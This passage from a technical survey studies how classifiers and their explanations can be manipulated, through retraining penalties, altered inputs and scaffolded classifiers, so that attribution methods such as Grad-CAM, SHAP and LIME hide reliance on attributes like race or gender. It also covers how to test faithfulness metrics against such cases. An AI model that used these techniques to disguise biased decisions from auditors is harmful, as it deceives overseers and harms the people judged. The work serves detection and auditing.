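$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert h_w(x_i) - h^t_i\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss on the $n$ training examples, $h_w(x_i)$ is the explainer's attribution for example $x_i$, and $h^t_i$ is the attribution the manipulator wants. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the manipulator will give up for a closer match to $h^t_i$.

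Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three image classifiers in this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one version, they aimed the penalty at Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from gradients at a late layer of the network, and the target map highlighted the frame of the picture, whatever the picture showed. By a threshold the researchers set themselves, the manipulation succeeded on 89% of 10,000 validation images for VGG19, 97% for ResNet50 and 82% for DenseNet121. Accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points.

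In a more ambitious version, the researchers tried to swap two explanations. They made composite pictures containing both elephants and fire engines, then trained each network so that the map for "elephant" would highlight the fire engines and the map for "fire engine" would highlight the elephants. With layer-wise relevance propagation as the explainer, the swap worked on about 95% of 200 held-out pictures for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121.

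Heo and colleagues emphasise that fooling one explainer often fools others, but the rates they report vary so widely that a tester has to check each explainer separately. The VGG19 network with swapped explanations also fooled Grad-CAM on 96.5% of pictures, while the one that made Grad-CAM highlight the border of the picture fooled relevance propagation on only 6%.

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, applied the idea to protected attributes. Their objective penalises only the gradient for the feature they want to hide, feature $j$:

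$$\mathcal{L}'(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(w) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

The symbol $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in record $i$, and $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$. The target for the hidden feature is zero, and the other features have no target, so the manipulator doesn't choose a foil. If $\alpha$ is too large, the network gives everyone the same output.

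The experiment covered ten sensitive features in four datasets: COMPAS, German Credit, a bank marketing dataset and Adult Income. The researchers trained ordinary networks with up to nine hidden layers, from ten random initialisations each, and then retrained them with the penalty. The table shows the results for gender in the Adult Income training data for networks with five hidden layers. Ranks run from 0 for the most important feature to 13 for the least. Guided backpropagation is a gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

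| Explainer | Mean rank of gender, before | Mean rank, after | Records with gender in the top five, before | Records, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | under 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,510 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 29 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | under 1 |

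Gender fell close to the bottom of the list for all six explainers, although the penalty involved only a gradient. The effect also appeared in test records that the researchers had not used in retraining.

Dimanov and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as small, but the predictions changed more than that suggests. When they hid race in COMPAS, test accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points, yet 18.4% of the predictions changed. Since each prediction is a yes or a no, about 10.5% of defendants must have gone from a correct prediction to a wrong one and about 7.8% from wrong to correct. Across the ten features, between 7% and 19% of test predictions changed, which is a lot for a manipulated model. The cause is probably the objective, which fits the new network to the labels and never compares it with the old one.

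### Why gradients can change when predictions don't

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* why gradient maps can be manipulated so freely. A small photograph might consist of 3,072 numbers, but most ways of changing those numbers produce static, and realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways. Because the training data varies only along those few directions, training determines how the network's output changes along them and leaves the other directions almost unconstrained. A gradient has a component for every direction, so most of it describes how the network behaves where there is no data.

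Two features are enough to see this. Suppose that every applicant to a lender opened a first credit account at the age of 20, so that the length of an applicant's credit history is always age minus 20. Measured in standard deviations from the average, age $a$ and credit history $c$ are then equal for everyone, and all the data lies on the line $c = a$. The lender's model uses age to set the probability of denial:

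$$s = 0.50 + 0.20\,a$$

Its gradient is 0.20 for age and 0 for credit history. The lender can now add any multiple of $c - a$, because this is zero for every real applicant:

$$\tilde{s} = 0.50 + 0.20\,a + \lambda\,(c - a)$$

The gradient becomes $0.20 - \lambda$ for age and $\lambda$ for credit history. With $\lambda = 0.20$, the gradient is zero for age and 0.20 for credit history. With $\lambda = 1$, it is −0.80 for age, so being older looks like an advantage. An applicant with $a = c = 1.5$ scores 0.80 in every version. The versions give different scores only to applicants who don't exist, such as one of the same age with an average credit history ($c = 0$), who scores 0.80 under the original model and 0.50 under the version with $\lambda = 0.20$.

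Anders and colleagues prove a general result for curved data that has $D$ input features but varies in only $d$ directions. For any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier with identical outputs on all the data, whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$ once both maps are rescaled so that no value is larger than 0.5 in size. If photographs with 3,072 features varied in only 30 directions, the error would be at most about 0.01. The proof assumes that the data varies in few directions, which is plausible for images but not for a table of ten loosely related features.

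A lender can get around this by adding redundant columns to the table. In the paper's credit example, a logistic regression gives gender (coded 1 for men and −1 for women) a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The lender adds a column for taxes paid, which are always 40% of income, and then adds $1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the score. Nobody's score changes, but the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes. For a man with an income of 1 on the lender's scale, Gradient × Input gives attributions of 0.9, 400.1 and −400. The income and tax attributions still add up to the original 0.1, but anyone who ranks features by the size of their attributions will put gender last.

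For neural networks, Anders and colleagues used a penalty like the one in the first formula, but replaced the prediction loss with the squared difference between the old and new networks' outputs. On three standard sets of small images, they trained networks whose maps showed the number 42 for every picture. The maps scored about 0.8 on a similarity index where 1 means identical to the target, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The mean squared difference between the old and new networks' class probabilities was on the order of 0.001. These small changes fit the definition of a manipulated model much better than the 7% to 19% of changed predictions above.

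The geometry also suggests a check, in which an auditor keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the data. In the age example, this leaves 0.10 for each feature, whatever $\lambda$ is. In the credit example, it leaves about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes in both the honest and manipulated models. With images, the auditor has to estimate which directions run along the data. Anders and colleagues did this for the simpler images by fitting a flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours. For colour photographs, they had to train a second network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike, and projected maps were considerably harder to manipulate even when the attacker targeted them directly.

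### What the builder knows about the retrained network

The builder of a scaffolded classifier writes its rule, but Heo and colleagues started from networks that had learned their rules from photographs, so the correct attributions are not known. The maps from before the manipulation can serve as a reference, but they may be wrong because an explainer produced them too.

Retraining may also change what the network relies on. The penalty used by Dimanov and colleagues falls equally whether the network stops using gender or keeps using it with a near-zero gradient. A network can use gender and still have a near-zero gradient because real records contain only two values for it. The network's output can be flat around each value and change sharply in between, so the gradient with respect to gender is zero at every real record even though the outputs differ for men and women.

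Dimanov and colleagues believe their networks mostly hid the feature. As a control, they trained networks with the sensitive feature held constant, so these networks couldn't use it. The manipulated networks were more accurate than the controls, which suggests the manipulated ones still got information from the feature. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because networks trained differently can differ in accuracy for other reasons.

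The table above is some evidence against their view. Integrated Gradients and the version of SHAP in this experiment both add up gradients along paths from a baseline to the record. If the output changed sharply between the two genders, a path from one to the other would cross the change, and gender would get a substantial score. But both methods ranked gender near the bottom. Perhaps the paths were sampled too coarsely to hit a narrow step, or the baseline for Integrated Gradients had the same gender as most records. It's also possible that the networks really did use gender less, in which case the attack would seem to fool every explainer at once.

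A direct test would be to switch only gender in each record and compare how much the output changes before and after retraining. The paper comes close with partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of a feature. These plots changed considerably for some of the hidden features. However, an average can hide effects that run in opposite directions for different people, so the tester should look at individual records. She should also use data in which the protected attribute varies independently of the other features. In Adult, switching gender can produce a woman listed as a husband, and the network's output for such a record is weak evidence of its output for real people.

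Measures of group fairness can't show whether a model relies on a sensitive feature such as age. Dimanov and colleagues give an example with five people and a model that ignores age. The model wrongly refuses the only young person and treats the other four correctly, so all of the deserving older people get the good outcome and none of the deserving young people do, which is the largest possible gap. In the experiments, retraining made some networks more unfair and others less. In the workshop version of the paper, Dimanov and colleagues add that unfairness increased consistently only in the shallower networks, a result they call surprising and do not explain.

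Heo and colleagues checked their networks with pixel-perturbation scores and concluded that the networks' reasoning had barely changed. This result supports their claim about the explainers. But if a tester uses such scores to establish the correct answer for a case, that case can't then be used to test perturbation metrics, because the test would be circular.

Attributions can also change without any deception. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) finds that the way distances between data points are measured can alter a classifier's explanations even when performance is similar. The paper doesn't study manipulation, but its finding is another reason to include an honest comparison. The tester should retrain a copy of the network without the penalty, for the same number of steps, and measure how much its attributions change.

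Combining both kinds of construction removes most of the doubt about reliance. The tester can first train a network on labels generated from the protected attribute alone, with the other features independent of it, and use the switching test to check whether the network learned this rule. She can then manipulate the gradients with the output-matching loss of Anders and colleagues and repeat the switching test. If each pair of records that differ only in the protected attribute gets the same two outputs as before, the attribute's effect on real people hasn't changed, whatever the gradient map shows.

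Choosing the foil also takes care. In the age example with $\lambda = 0.20$, the manipulated formula simplifies to $0.50 + 0.20\,c$, which doesn't contain age. An attribution to credit history is then correct about the formula, and no actual applicant could show that age was the "real" reason. Credit history is a perfect *proxy feature*, a feature correlated with the protected attribute that can stand in for it. The gender example is a better test case because income and taxes are redundant with each other but not with gender.

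### Altering the input

Changing the input avoids the problems of retraining, since the network's weights stay as they were. The manipulator looks for an altered input $x'$ close to the original $x$ that minimises

$$\bigl\lVert h(x') - h^t\bigr\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\bigl\lVert g(x') - g(x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

where $h$ gives the attribution, $h^t$ is the target map, $g$ gives the network's outputs, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for changing them. This is the form in Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. An earlier version comes from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, who searched for a small change $\delta$ that solves

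$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{D}\bigl(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

and leaves the predicted class the same. $\mathcal{D}$ measures how different the two maps are, and the constraint says that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Their search could push the map away from the original without specifying where it should go, or concentrate it on a chosen region. In one picture of a truck, it moved the highlighted area to a cloud.

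Dombrowski and colleagues ran their search on VGG-16, using 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each of six explainers. In each run, they selected two images, computed the map for one, and altered the other until its map matched. For example, an image of a dog could be given the map of a cat image. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals. The network predicted the same class for each altered image as for its original, and the median change in its output was on the order of 0.001.

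Small changes to the input can have such large effects because networks contain sharp corners. Take a network that outputs the larger of two numbers, $\max(a, b)$. At $a = 1.01$ and $b = 1.00$, the output is 1.01 and the gradient is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. At $a = 1.00$ and $b = 1.01$, the output is still 1.01, but the gradient is 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Real networks have many such corners because their standard building block, the ReLU, is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it.

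Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the gradient can turn quickly only where the surface bends sharply. If we replace each ReLU with a rounded version, whose corner gets sharper as a parameter $\beta$ grows, the normalised gradient maps at two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface satisfy

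$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le \beta\,C\,d(p, p_0)$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the weights. A small $\beta$ therefore limits the manipulation. With $\beta = 1$ in the two-number example, both points get a gradient of about 0.5 for each input. In the image experiments, explaining the pictures with a rounded copy of the network recovered the original maps, and so did SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies. SmoothGrad also made retraining attacks harder: Heo and colleagues lost about 10 points of accuracy (counting the network's five best guesses) before they got a convincingly false map from it.

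Altered inputs have a basic weakness as test cases for faithfulness. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient map is correct at both the original and the altered input, because it measures the network's sensitivity at each point and that sensitivity really has changed. A good score for the altered picture's map is therefore not necessarily wrong. The builder also doesn't know what the network relied on in either picture, since this is again an ordinary trained network.

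Much of the change would occur without deliberate manipulation. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels in 512 correctly classified ImageNet images. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The deliberate attacks were far more effective, but a tester who counted every changed map as a deception would also be counting a lot of ordinary instability.

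Altered inputs are better suited to testing stability metrics, since each altered picture is designed to have a different map from its original. A tester can also run a limited faithfulness test by scoring the altered picture's map as an explanation of the original picture. The original's own gradient is then the correct answer by definition, and the other map is wrong but looks realistic. This test works only for metrics that measure the effect of very small input changes. In the two-number example, the gradient at the first point puts all the weight on $a$, yet replacing $a$ with zero lowers the output by only 0.01, because $b$ is almost as large. A deletion metric could therefore correctly show little difference between the two maps.

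## Deciding which explanation of a manipulated model is correct

A scaffolded classifier rejects real applicants because of race, so the earlier sections treated race as the correct attribution. But the classifier also responds to its foil feature, such as job tenure, on off-manifold inputs. An attribution that ranks job tenure first is therefore wrong about real decisions, although it correctly describes part of the function. A defender of SHAP could argue that SHAP described the function correctly, and that it is not an error for a metric to score the job-tenure attribution higher.

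Whether this defence works depends on what an attribution should describe. Researchers have argued about that for years, mostly over one term in the Shapley formula and mostly with ordinary models in mind.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The disputed term is $v(S)$, the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. It has a conditional version (also called observational) and an interventional one:

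$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the applicant's values for the known features, and $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the remaining features. The conditional version, which Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP, averages over real people who share the applicant's known values. The interventional version, the usual approximation, takes the unknown values from a random person.

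Suppose half of a lender's applicants are Black and the town has two postcodes of equal size. In one postcode 95% of the applicants are Black, and in the other 95% are white. The model receives both features but uses only race, with an output of 1 (refuse) for Black applicants and 0 for white ones. For a Black applicant from the mostly Black postcode, the two versions give these expected outputs:

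| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Postcode | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaged over the two possible orders, the conditional values are

$$\phi_{\text{race}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.95)\bigr] = 0.275, \qquad \phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.95-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.225,$$

and the interventional values are 0.5 for race and 0 for postcode.

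So the conditional version gives nearly half the credit to a feature the model never uses. With a perfect proxy, the split would be exactly even. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses that perfect case to argue that SHAP's definition is wrong and its approximation right, because under the conditional version a nonzero score no longer implies that the model depends on the feature. The paper points out that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it and let the others vary as they normally do, since conditioning on it also picks up the influence of everything correlated with it.

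Now suppose the lender switches to a model that uses only postcode. The interventional values become 0.5 for postcode and 0 for race, although the new model gives 95% of applicants the same decision as before. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes the extreme case, in which a perfect proxy, as in the last section's age example, lets anyone drop race from the formula without changing any real output, and the interventional value for race falls to zero. Frye and colleagues, who wrote the paper, altered a network to hide its use of sex, and the altered network agreed with the original on 98.5% of the data. In their view, two models that treat real people identically have the same bias and should get the same explanation. Conditional values always give two such models the same explanation because they depend only on a model's outputs for real data.

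### The same formulas on a scaffolded classifier

The postcode example favours the interventional version if we want to know which column the model used. A scaffolded classifier reverses this, and we can work out a small example exactly.

Suppose a lender's table has a column for race, a column for job tenure (short or long), and nine columns that record the same income in different ways, such as per week and per year. Race, tenure and income are independent, half the applicants are Black, and half have short tenure. No two applicants have the same income. The classifier refuses Black applicants if the nine income columns agree, as they do for every real applicant. If the columns disagree, it refuses anyone with short tenure instead.

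For a Black applicant with short tenure, the conditional version uses only real people's records, in which the income columns always agree, so race gets the full 0.5 and tenure gets 0. The interventional version mixes her record with a random person's. Whenever some of the income columns are hers and some are the other person's, they disagree and the tenure rule applies. When features are revealed in random order, tenure falls between the first and last income columns with probability 8/10. In those orders, revealing tenure raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so tenure gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Race gets the remaining 0.1, and the income columns get 0.

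| Model | Conditional values | Interventional values |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race, with postcode as a 95% proxy | race 0.275, postcode 0.225 | race 0.5, postcode 0 |
| Scaffolded classifier with tenure as foil | race 0.5, tenure 0 | race 0.1, tenure 0.4 |

The strength of the effect depends on how redundant the table's columns are. With only two income columns, race would still rank first under the interventional version, by 0.33 to 0.17.

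The interventional version favours tenure here because it changes many inputs at once. Changing only the applicant's race leaves her income columns in agreement and turns the refusal into an approval, while changing only her tenure doesn't affect the decision. So someone who thinks an explanation should describe the effects of interventions can still accept race as the correct answer, as long as each intervention is a single change to a real record.

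### Arguments for each position

Rawal and colleagues take the on-manifold view and apply it to metrics as well as explainers. They hold that a metric's score for an explanation should not change when only the model's off-manifold behaviour changes. By this principle, an explanation of the scaffolded classifier that cites race is correct, and one that cites tenure is spurious.

They go too far in saying that an explanation of the model's behaviour at one point should ideally not depend on its behaviour at another. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every attribution, because race can only matter in comparison with what happens to people of another race. Their own metric, AXE, also uses other records. The claim is defensible if it means only that the comparisons should come from real data.

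There is also evidence that off-manifold comparisons mislead even when nobody has manipulated the model. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden binary variable. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features indicated the opposite value from the rest. A model trained to detect outliers classified every point correctly, so the natural explanation of an outlier is its first five features. Interventional Shapley values failed to rank those five on top for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, partly because mixing records created new outliers. Conditional values failed far less often. The reference answer comes from how the data was made, and the model's perfect accuracy makes it likely, though not certain, that it used the same five features.

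Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional and conditional Shapley values suit different purposes. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value. When they set up to ten features to their averages, in order of rank, the predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. In a second experiment, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and conditional values recovered more of the 40 because they spread credit across the group.

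The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. For a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its slope times its distance from the average, as in the first section. Setting the feature to its average lowers the predicted log odds by exactly this amount, so the interventional ranking had to perform best. Chen and colleagues give the same formula as the reason for their result. The formula shows that interventional values measure what would move the model's output, but the experiment was designed on the assumption that an explanation should measure this.

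They do say that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the setting in which people use it, which is particularly unhelpful for judging its impact on real populations. An example from Chen and colleagues supports the objection. They trained a linear model of mortality on four health and income measures from 25,535 people and left out body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with the measures the model used. They note that the same effect could expose a model that depends on an excluded sensitive feature through its proxies. For the lender that uses only postcode, the conditional value of race is 0.225 and the interventional value is 0.

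Defenders of interventional values reasonably reply that conditional values can't show whether the lender's program reads the race column, which an investigator sometimes needs to know. Off-manifold behaviour can also start to matter when the lender enters a new market or a clerk mistypes an income. I still side with Rawal and colleagues about the scaffolded classifier, because its response to tenure affects no current applicant and exists only to mislead an explainer.

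### Tying the correct answer to a question

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to state such disagreements precisely by splitting a faithfulness metric into the comparisons it makes, the model response it rewards, and the way it combines the results. Comprehensiveness and PGI both disturb the top-ranked features, but comprehensiveness rewards only a fall in the output, while PGI rewards a change in either direction. The two sides in the dispute over scaffolded classifiers disagree about comparisons, since one compares the applicant only with real people and the other also uses mixed records.

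Shanklin and colleagues think an explanation's purpose should settle these choices, and they apply this view to US credit-denial notices. The official interpretation of the lending rules requires the stated reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored". One of its example methods for picking reasons compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this, but their illustration used a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

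Even then, the correct explanation can be disputed. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. People can therefore defend two different lists, even though nobody has manipulated this model and its formula is fully known. A tester should avoid interactions in the biased rule, or say in advance how the correct attribution handles them.

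Shanklin and colleagues don't discuss manipulated models, but the notice rules give a fairly clear answer for both examples above. The lender that uses race scored race and did not score postcode, which matches the interventional ranking. The scaffolded classifier also scored race for every real applicant, which matches the conditional ranking. Neither formula gives the right answer for notices in both cases. A better question for a tester is "Which feature, changed on its own in this real record, would change the decision?" The answer is race both times. (The question breaks down for a rule that refuses anyone with either of two faults, since correcting one fault changes nothing for a person who has both.)

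Whether a metric passes a test depends on the question being asked. A metric that gives the tenure attribution a better score than the race attribution fails as a guide to what decided the application, but it passes as a measure of how the function responds to mixed records. A metric that gives race the better score would fail on that second question. Test results should therefore include the question alongside the score. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know what decided real applications, so a metric that passes only on the question about mixed records is little use to her.

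### When a changed attribution reflects changed reasoning

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that manipulating an input may change a model's reasoning without changing its prediction, in which case a faithful attribution should change too. Many researchers have instead taken a changed attribution with an unchanged prediction as proof that the explainer is unreliable. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because even a model that chose between two classes at random would repeat its prediction half the time.

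Ju and colleagues tested this with a text model whose reasoning is partly visible. One component selects a few words, and a second component classifies the text from those words alone. They replaced words with synonyms, searching for changes that kept the prediction but altered the selection as much as possible. On movie-review sentences, replacing 10% of the words left 31.8% of the examples with no overlap between the old and new selections. Replacing 20% raised this to 50.5%. In these examples, the model can't have been classifying from the same evidence. The search looked for the worst case in an unusual kind of model, so these figures show that reasoning can change in this way but are weak evidence of how often it does.

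The objection disqualifies tests that alter the inputs to an ordinary trained network and treat the original attribution as correct for the altered input. These include tests that use the altered photographs in the last section, or sentences altered in the same way. Ju and colleagues suggest training the model to resist such alterations and excluding low-confidence predictions. Both make a change in the model's reasoning less likely but don't rule it out.

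Manna and Sett avoid the objection by using altered sentences that flip the prediction, arguing that the model's reasoning must then differ. This isn't always true. In the linear loan model from the first section, moving an average applicant's debt from slightly below average to slightly above it can flip the decision, but the slopes are the same on both sides. Manna and Sett keep only altered sentences that the model classifies with at least 70% confidence, which removes many borderline flips. They describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The test can show that an attribution should have changed, but not which attribution is correct.

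The objection largely doesn't apply to manipulated models, because the input stays the same and the builder knows the rule the model follows. Ju and colleagues discuss these models separately and object that scaffolding works only on people who use explainers without looking inside the model. They see no compelling reason to work that way. But a regulator without access to the model has no choice. A tester loses nothing by looking inside, because she is testing the metric.

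The objection applies again when a tester combines the two kinds of manipulation. If the tester alters a real record and gives it to a scaffolded classifier, the detector may treat the altered record as artificial and apply the harmless rule. With a coin-flip foil, the prediction would stay the same about half the time, even though the reason for it had changed from race to the foil.

### Checks before trusting a case

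The tester should begin by comparing the manipulated model with the intended rule on real data. High agreement is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the intended rule. The race model and the postcode model above agree on 95% of applicants, so only the decisions on the other 5% show which rule is in use. The tester should therefore check who is in the disagreeing group as well as how large it is. For a scaffolded classifier, she should also use the record of which rule handled each applicant.

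The tester can then look for pairs of real applicants who differ only in race, the protected attribute, and pairs who differ only in the foil. If the model uses only race, the first kind of pair should get different decisions and the second kind should get the same decision. Real pairs are safer than edited records because a detector may treat an edited record as artificial. With many columns, exact matches will be rare, so she will have to accept close matches or generate data that contains exact ones.

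A strong proxy makes such pairs rare. With 1,000 applicants in the postcode example, each postcode has 500 people, 25 of whom belong to its minority group. At most 50 separate pairs can therefore share a postcode but differ in race. There would be about five if the proxy were 99.5% accurate, and none if it were perfect.

The tester should therefore measure how closely the foil follows the protected attribute before building anything. Suppose the foil matches race for a share $q$ of applicants, with both features evenly split. For a race-only model and an applicant whose foil matches, the conditional values differ by

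$$\phi_{\text{race}} - \phi_{\text{foil}} = 1 - q.$$

The gap is 0.5 with an unrelated foil ($q = 0.5$) but only 0.05 at $q = 0.95$, a correlation of 0.9. It shrinks in the same way for a metric that scores features by how well they recover the model's outputs in real data, because race recovers every output and the foil recovers a share $q$ of them. When $q$ is high, such a metric could fail to separate the two attributions because the foil was badly chosen.

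Slack and colleagues' synthetic foils pass this check. Their foil for German Credit was an existing column in the dataset, so a tester should measure its relationship with gender before using it.

Checking one column at a time can also miss a proxy formed by several columns together. In Communities and Crime, for instance, the other groups' population shares determine the white share, to the extent that all the shares add up to one. A tester can detect this by training a separate model to predict the protected attribute from all the other columns. If that model succeeds, she should remove the redundant columns or generate data without them.

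## Testing perturbation metrics on a hidden protected attribute

Rawal and colleagues tested PGI, PGU and their own metric, AXE, on ten scaffolded classifiers, which they built using the same method and three datasets as Slack and colleagues. Two of the classifiers use German Credit, one to attack LIME and one to attack SHAP. Four use COMPAS and four use Communities and Crime, because on those datasets the researchers attacked each explainer once with one foil and once with two.

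Each hand-written attribution gives all its importance to a single feature: the protected attribute, a foil, or another column. The researchers scored every attribution with each metric and averaged the scores by type. A metric passed a case if the protected attribute's average was better than each foil's.

### Results for the ten classifiers

AXE passed all ten cases, PGI passed seven and PGU passed three. The table covers the six classifiers with one foil. Each cell gives the average score for attributions to the protected attribute, to the foil and to other columns, in that order.

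| Classifier | PGI (high is better) | PGU (low is better) | AXE (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, against LIME | 0.032 / 0.148 / 0.018 | 0.486 / 0.536 / 0.483 | 1.000 / 0.680 / 0.617 |
| German Credit, against SHAP | 0.037 / 0 / 0.037 | 0.475 / 0.529 / 0.478 | 0.990 / 0.690 / 0.622 |
| COMPAS, against LIME | 0.006 / 0 / 0.067 | 0.481 / 0.479 / 0.431 | 0.992 / 0.739 / 0.534 |
| COMPAS, against SHAP | 0.006 / 0.035 / 0.009 | 0.091 / 0.077 / 0.090 | 0.968 / 0.761 / 0.527 |
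| Communities and Crime, against LIME | 0.103 / 0 / 0.029 | 0.479 / 0.460 / 0.481 | 1.000 / 0.765 / 0.793 |
| Communities and Crime, against SHAP | 0.089 / 0.006 / 0.005 | 0.446 / 0.429 / 0.448 | 0.985 / 0.765 / 0.790 |

PGI's worst failure is in the first row, where the classifier decides real applications by gender, yet PGI gave the loan rate 0.148 and gender only 0.032. PGI also failed on both COMPAS classifiers aimed at SHAP. In the version with two foils, the foils scored 0.039 and 0.041, while race scored 0.005.

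PGU's results are much closer. On COMPAS against LIME, it failed by 0.002 because race scored 0.481 and the foil 0.479. On Communities and Crime against LIME with two foils, it passed by 0.002 because the protected attribute scored 0.534 and both foils 0.536.

Rawal and colleagues pool the two perturbation metrics and report a 50% error rate, which hides the difference between them. A metric that scored at random would pass a case with one foil half the time and a case with two foils a third of the time, so it would pass about 4.3 of the ten cases. PGI passed more than that and PGU passed fewer. Ten cases are too few to estimate either rate precisely, and a later section quantifies the uncertainty.

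### How noise activates the harmless rule

The German Credit failure shows the mechanism most clearly. The biased rule ignores the loan rate, so noise on the loan rate can change the output only through the harmless rule. The harmless rule was rarely or never used on unaltered records, since gender alone recovered every output (the AXE score of 1.000). The noise must therefore have made the detector classify some records as artificial. This is to be expected because the detector was trained to recognise LIME's Gaussian noise, and PGI adds Gaussian noise too. If the two rules disagree about half the time, an average change of 0.148 means that the detector classified roughly 30% of the altered records as artificial.

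The other German Credit classifier applies the same biased rule to real applicants and has the same foil, but its detector learned to recognise SHAP's artificial records. Adding noise to the loan rate never changed the classifier's output, and PGI passed. So PGI passed on one classifier and failed on the other because their detectors differed.

PGI also scores gender and COMPAS's race column too low, probably because they are yes-or-no features. Adding a little noise might turn a 1 into 1.07, which doesn't move anyone into another group. Race scored only 0.005 or 0.006 in all four COMPAS cases, although it decided nearly every output. In Communities and Crime, the protected attribute is the white share of the population, which runs from about 3% to almost 100%. A small change can move a community across the biased rule's threshold. PGI for this attribute was between 0.089 and 0.103, and the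 metric passed all four Communities and Crime cases.

This suggests switching the value of a yes-or-no feature instead of adding noise to it. If the detector still classified the altered record as real, switching race would change every output and switching the foil would change none. The tester would have to check that the detector does so.

In the two COMPAS failures against SHAP, the foils' PGI scores may partly reflect decisions the foils really made. Race takes two values in COMPAS, so a lookup by race finds people of the same race, and AXE's score for race is close to the share of records on which the classifier agreed with the biased rule. That share was 96.8% with one foil and 95.6% with two. Because the harmless rule would match the biased rule by chance about half the time, it probably decided about 6% and 9% of real records. If noise on a foil changed the output for half of those,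 PGI would be about 0.03 and 0.04, close to the published 0.035 and 0.04. Another possibility is that the noisy foil values triggered the detector.

### Why PGU stays near 0.5

Rawal and colleagues describe PGU as perturbing the "top-n most unimportant inputs", which would mean a single feature when $n = 1$. The OpenXAI definition from the first section instead holds the top $n$ features fixed and perturbs all the others. The experiment almost certainly used the OpenXAI definition. PGI measures the effect of noise on one feature, and none of its averages exceeds 0.148. PGU is close to 0.5 in eight of the ten cases, which is too large an effect to plausibly come from noise on one feature.

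A two-bit scaffold explains the 0.5. Let race $r$ and the foil $b$ be independent coin flips. The classifier outputs $r$ for real records and $b$ for records the detector classifies as artificial. PGU adds noise to nearly every column, so we assume the detector classifies every perturbed record as artificial.

| Race $r$ | Foil $b$ | Output before noise | Output after noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
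| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
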